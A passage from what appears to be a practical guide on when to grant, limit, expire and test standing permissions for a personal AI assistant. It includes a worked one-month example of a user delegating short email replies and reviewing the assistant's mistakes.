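*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends standing permissions for routine tasks that have low stakes and are easy to reverse. *Delegation Rights* adds that users should know which data they are exposing, for how long, and which actions still need separate confirmation. For a personal assistant, this leads to four conditions for granting one:

1. The user has read at least 20 requests of the same kind, with no important corrections or regrets.
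2. The user could live with a mistake in one of every seven such actions.
3. The permission names the action, the recipients, the data and an end date.
4. It excludes purchases, permanent deletions, new recipients and attachments.

The second condition uses the same calculation as the planted requests. An assistant that makes twenty good proposals in a row could still have an error rate of up to about 14%, so that record can be enough to let it confirm lunch but not pay invoices.

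If the user regrets even one action the assistant took under a permission, they should narrow the permission so that the assistant goes back to asking first in similar cases. If the user can't describe those cases clearly, it is better to withdraw the permission altogether.

A permission should end on its expiry date, when the user hasn't needed it for a month, or when the maker changes the assistant's model, since the 20 good proposals that justified it came from the old model. The software should end it automatically, because few people remember to review old settings. Michael and Roesner found that most of the commercial agents they examined let users change earlier permissions, so users of those agents can at least end a permission by hand.

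Rules also need testing. Yan built software that sorted tools into categories by their descriptions. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. After writing such a rule, the user should ask the assistant to do something harmless that the rule forbids, such as deleting an empty test file.

### One month of the running example

Suppose the example user starts a 30-day month with 8 requests a day. Two of the 6 daily messages are short replies about social plans.

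| Days | What the user decides | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | To answer every request. All 20 of the short replies are fine. | 8 |
| 11–18 | To let the assistant send short replies to Anna and two friends without asking, with no attachments, until day 30. | 6 |
| 19–30 | To limit this to plans already in the calendar, after the assistant accepts a lunch the user didn't want. About one reply a day still qualifies. | 7 |

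The user answers 212 real requests instead of 240 and saves 14 minutes, which is less than the monthly check takes. The user also has to apologize to Anna about lunch. This arrangement works only if the software can treat short replies separately from other email.

During the month, the user catches four of five planted requests and misses one that has Anna's name but the wrong address. With so few requests, the true miss rate could be as high as 66%, so the score is a poor measure of the user's attention in general. But this kind of mistake is easy to guard against, so the user asks for a warning whenever an address isn't in their contacts.

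On day 30, a message from the unapproved account gets no reply, and the five closed cards on the task board match the records. The stop command ends the test task but doesn't cancel the scheduled mail summary, which runs the next morning. The user turns off the schedule by hand and repeats the test before relying on the command again.

The permission for short replies has expired. Eleven of the last 12 replies were fine, but in the other the assistant told a friend "See you at 7" after the user had moved the dinner to 8 without updating the calendar. The user corrected it in time. Renewing the permission would save about 15 minutes over the next month but risk another wrong time. The user decides the saving isn't worth the risk and goes back to 8 requests a day.
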